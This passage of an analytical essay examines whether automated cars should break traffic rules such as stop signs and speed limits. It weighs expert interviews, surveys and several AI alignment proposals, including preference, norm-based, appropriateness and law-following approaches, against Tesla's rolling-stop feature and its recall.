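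They also considered an objection from legal philosophy, that human dignity consists partly in applying the law to oneself instead of having a machine enforce it. They answered that drivers would still have plenty of other traffic rules to apply, and that safety matters more on the road than this kind of self-government. That answer seems right for speed, but it gets weaker with each rule that a machine takes over.

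Since July 2024, the European Union has required new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which warns a speeding driver or makes the accelerator harder to press. Drivers can override it.

Nyholm and Smids claimed that if automated cars prove much safer, anyone who keeps driving acquires a duty either to switch or to take extra precautions. Waymo's injury figures make it more plausible than it was in 2018 that automated cars are much safer on city streets. Most people still can't switch because no such car is on sale to them, so for now the duty would mostly mean accepting a precaution such as a speed limiter.

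*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) notes that researchers have found every strategy proposed so far for reconciling human and automated driving compromises values such as safety, democracy or accountability. Towns can also change the road. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) treats infrastructure as part of what orders behaviour on the road, along with norms, rules and laws. For example, if a town replaces a needless stop sign with a yield sign, both human drivers and automated cars can lawfully roll through an empty junction.

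### Breaking rules for the sake of safety

Reed and colleagues also want automated vehicles to break some rules, but they don't want them to copy people, whose driving they consider a doubtful model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Traffic law relies on human discretion, and strict obedience is sometimes more dangerous than a breach.
2. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which a breach would be safer.
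3. A system trained on examples of driving can't learn why a breach is right, so it can't apply the reason to new situations or justify what it did.
4. Vehicles therefore need an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores possible actions by how well they serve human values, with safety first.
5. Legislators should define the formula after public consultation, and revise it as experience accumulates.

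The first step is convincing but applies to few situations. Reed and colleagues reviewed responses to the British Law Commissions. Respondents who favoured allowing some speeding gave examples such as finishing an overtaking manoeuvre before an oncoming car arrives. One proposal limited the speeding to 5 or 10 seconds. In ten seconds, a car travels about 45 metres further at 70 mph than at 60. That may be enough to get it back into its lane, but such a short allowance wouldn't let it match speeding traffic for a whole journey. Other respondents replied that a driver who needs to speed to finish overtaking shouldn't have started, and that any tolerance would become the real speed limit.

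Dutch law's general ban on dangerous driving already supports the second step, since its exceptions are endless. The third step is too hasty, because a network can reliably pull over for ambulances without encoding the reason people do so. Reed and colleagues argue more convincingly that any set of recordings will miss most rare events and that a learned decision is difficult to explain in court.

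The fourth step shifts the difficulty to weighing safety against comfort and travel time. Reed and colleagues report that everyone who answered a poll at a 2021 conference agreed that AI should put safety above both. Taken literally, that rule would keep the car parked, because every trip carries some risk. A usable rule has to specify how many seconds of delay are acceptable to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of an injury.

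Reed and colleagues are right that elected representatives have a better claim than a car company to set that figure, and developers told Reed's team they would welcome the guidance. But politicians rarely volunteer to set such figures, and the British Parliament left the details to ministers.

The formula is hard to apply to an empty stop sign because the result depends on how often full and rolling stops injure people. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 100 million full stops leads to an injury from a rear-end collision, and one in 50 million rolling stops injures a pedestrian. The formula then favours stopping, but it would favour rolling if the rates were reversed.

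Finding out which is true would require one fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that stops at every stop sign and another that rolls through every one. Each fleet would pass about 110 million signs a year. After ten years, the expected totals would be 11 injuries for the first fleet and 22 for the second, a gap that chance could still plausibly explain. Reed and colleagues suggest simulating rare events, but whoever builds the simulation has to assume how often the cameras miss a child, and the two sides disagree about that rate.

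### What experts and the public want

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from academia and six from industry. Most were from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. The specialists watched a video in which an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The road has a solid double yellow line. The oncoming lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

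Only one of the 18 experts explicitly said the car should stay behind the cyclist, and that person was the only specialist in the legal side of automated vehicles. At least six thought it should overtake. They argued that following would frustrate the passenger, unsettle the cyclist and disrupt traffic, which could create new risks. Suryana and colleagues concluded that the experts would not compromise on safety but thought that whether the car should obey traffic law depended on the circumstances.

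The interviews are weaker support for rule-breaking than they appear from the "one in 18" figure. The interviewers asked what would happen next, not what should happen, so many of the experts gave only a prediction. Five described the human taking over to pass the cyclist, which means a person breaks the rule instead of the car, and isn't possible in a driverless car. Another believed overtaking was legal, because British law lets drivers cross the line to pass a cyclist doing 10 mph or less.

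The experts who favoured overtaking also seem to have treated the double line mainly as a legal obstacle. Authorities often paint such lines where drivers can't see far enough ahead. Suppose a car doing 30 mph has to gain 25 metres on a cyclist doing 15 mph to pass. That takes nearly 4 seconds, in which the car and an oncoming vehicle also doing 30 mph would together cover about 100 metres. A lane that looks empty is therefore safe to enter only if the car can see at least that far.

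Some individual answers were neither simply for nor against copying human drivers. A researcher in AI ethics wanted automated cars to stop at a red light even when there was no danger, as a mark of respect for shared norms, but thought a car would look "stupid" if it stayed behind the cyclist when the oncoming lane was empty. A safety consultant thought cars should match the speed of traffic above the limit if keeping to the limit was riskier, but should obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore them.

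Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from the interviews: safety comes first, the car obeys the law by default, and it may act pragmatically where strict obedience gets in the way of legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, if safety is "fully maintained". Under these guidelines, a car may roll through a stop sign at an empty intersection if that is as safe as stopping. Musk and Koopman could both accept the guidelines and still disagree about Tesla's feature.

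There is little direct evidence of public opinion. The Law Commissions' consultation gives a rough indication, though it wasn't a representative survey. Small majorities of respondents accepted mounting the pavement in an emergency, but only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. Support fell as the reason came closer to convenience, which is also the usual reason for a rolling stop.

In a small simulator experiment published in 2017, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues found that participants preferred an automated car that drove more defensively than they did. They tended to choose the style they thought was their own, although they drove more aggressively than that. Copying their driving would therefore have given them a car they liked less.

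Two surveys covered similar questions with larger groups. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, asked 352 people how they drove and how they expected a self-driving car to drive. Tolbert and Nojoumian (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*, surveyed 52 people in the United States, 64 in Germany and 41 in Panama. With national groups that small, results from two countries would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

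People can want an automated vehicle to drive more gently than they do without wanting it to drive legally. For example, someone who drives 10 mph over the speed limit might want his car to drive only 5 mph over.

People may also want different things from their own cars and from everyone else's. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six online surveys with a total of 1,928 participants. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. The surveys asked about imaginary crashes rather than everyday driving, but someone could similarly want his own car to roll through stop signs and want the cars outside his daughter's school to stop.

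### Three proposals at an empty stop sign

The stop sign is also a test case for general theories of how AI systems should behave. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the idea that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. They propose aligning each system with normative standards that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on.

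On this view, a late passenger's wish to roll through a stop sign doesn't settle whether the car should do it, because pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers also have a stake in how the car behaves. Tesla's profiles, which let one driver authorise rolling stops around everybody else, would be hard to justify.

But the proposal describes how to negotiate a standard, and nobody has negotiated one for this case. If the vehicle code is treated as the agreed standard, the car stops. If the standard is what a good driver does, people will disagree about whether the car should stop, since many who roll through empty junctions think of themselves as good drivers.

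Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a theory of appropriateness in the same year. They argue that people mostly decide how to act by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this, rather than by calculating what they want. What counts as appropriate varies with the setting and the community, and people maintain it by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour. Some norms are explicit, as laws are, and others are unwritten.

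This theory describes the rolling stop well, but what it implies for an automated car depends on whom the car is compared with. At a quiet junction, police rarely penalise a driver who rolls, and the driver behind may honk at one who waits too long. Those reactions suggest that rolling is appropriate for people. It is less clear who counts as "a person like me" for a Tesla. The car should roll if the comparison is with human drivers, but it should stop if the comparison is with other automated cars, because the relevant penalty is then the 2022 recall. That penalty didn't exist during the fifteen months the feature was in use, so a developer who relied only on reactions would have concluded that the feature was appropriate.

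In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues made a rival proposal called law-following AI. It mainly concerns AI agents that do skilled work on computers, particularly in high-stakes settings such as government. They argue that these agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. The proposal covers a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that current AI systems can reason about laws in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate each law into code.

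Stop signs are far from the core of criminal law, so applying the proposal to them stretches it. If a developer does apply it, the car simply stops, as the traffic code requires. Following the law is harder when rules conflict, as they do for the truck beside the double line. An agent that reads the law like a lawyer could look for an exception or a defence, but in some places it won't find one.

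| What the car follows | What it does at an empty stop sign |
|---|---|
| The passenger's preferences | Rolls if the passenger wants it to |
| Standards for its role (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Stops if the vehicle code counts as the agreed standard; otherwise unsettled |
| Appropriateness (Leibo and colleagues) | Rolls or stops, depending on whose behaviour and reactions count |
| The law (O'Keefe and colleagues) | Stops |

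### When written and practised norms conflict

Neither of the two norm-based proposals settles whether a car should stop fully at a stop sign or roll through. The formal rule is a norm, and so is the practice of rolling, at least on a loose definition, so a car following the norms would have to do both. A developer can choose between them by appealing to the law, common practice, safety or considered approval, but that standard has to come from outside the norms.

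The problem is limited because written and practised norms usually agree. Drivers are supposed to stop at red lights and overwhelmingly do, so a car that follows either norm will stop. But regulators and companies argue about the cases where the norms diverge, and the theory helps least in those cases.

Defenders of norm-based alignment can reasonably reply that societies have norms not only about how to behave but also about which norms count, how to change them and who decides disputes. H.L.A. Hart, whose park example the Law Commissions borrowed, made such secondary rules central to his account of law. Legislatures, regulators and courts apply them every day, and under norm-based alignment AI systems should follow these institutions too. On this view, the further standard comes from within a society's own norms. For example, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on which of two conflicting priority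 rules came first, and NHTSA pressed Tesla until it withdrew a feature that let its cars roll through stop signs.

Rolling through a stop sign can be tolerable in a person but unacceptable in a product. A police officer who ignores a rolling stop is using discretion about one driver, whereas NHTSA was considering a feature in more than 50,000 cars. Both can be right, but a developer should look to NHTSA because it has judged automated cars.

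Developers still have to use judgement, because institutions disagree. The Dutch vehicle authority approved a 50% speed margin that the Swedish Transport Administration thought should not exist. Institutions can also be slow, so a developer often has to choose before any of them has ruled. In that case, the written rule is the better default. A legislature has already considered what drivers should do at a stop sign, and a developer that copies common practice is overruling the legislature on the basis of what drivers habitually do. If the developer thinks the rule is foolish for automated cars, it can ask for an exemption or a change in the law, as Tesla did for some of its functions in Europe.

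With that default, norm-based alignment comes close to law-following in cases like the stop sign. The two still differ where the law is vague or contradicts itself, because a car can then use custom to decide how to merge or whether to pass a truck, until a court or regulator rules otherwise.

A regulator's silence is hard to interpret. NHTSA has neither publicly objected to Tesla's Mad Max profile nor approved it. A company could reasonably take a regulator's long silence about a known practice as tolerance, as human drivers do. But a company with hundreds of thousands of cars on the road also changes what is normal, so the regulator may later have to judge a practice that those cars helped make common.
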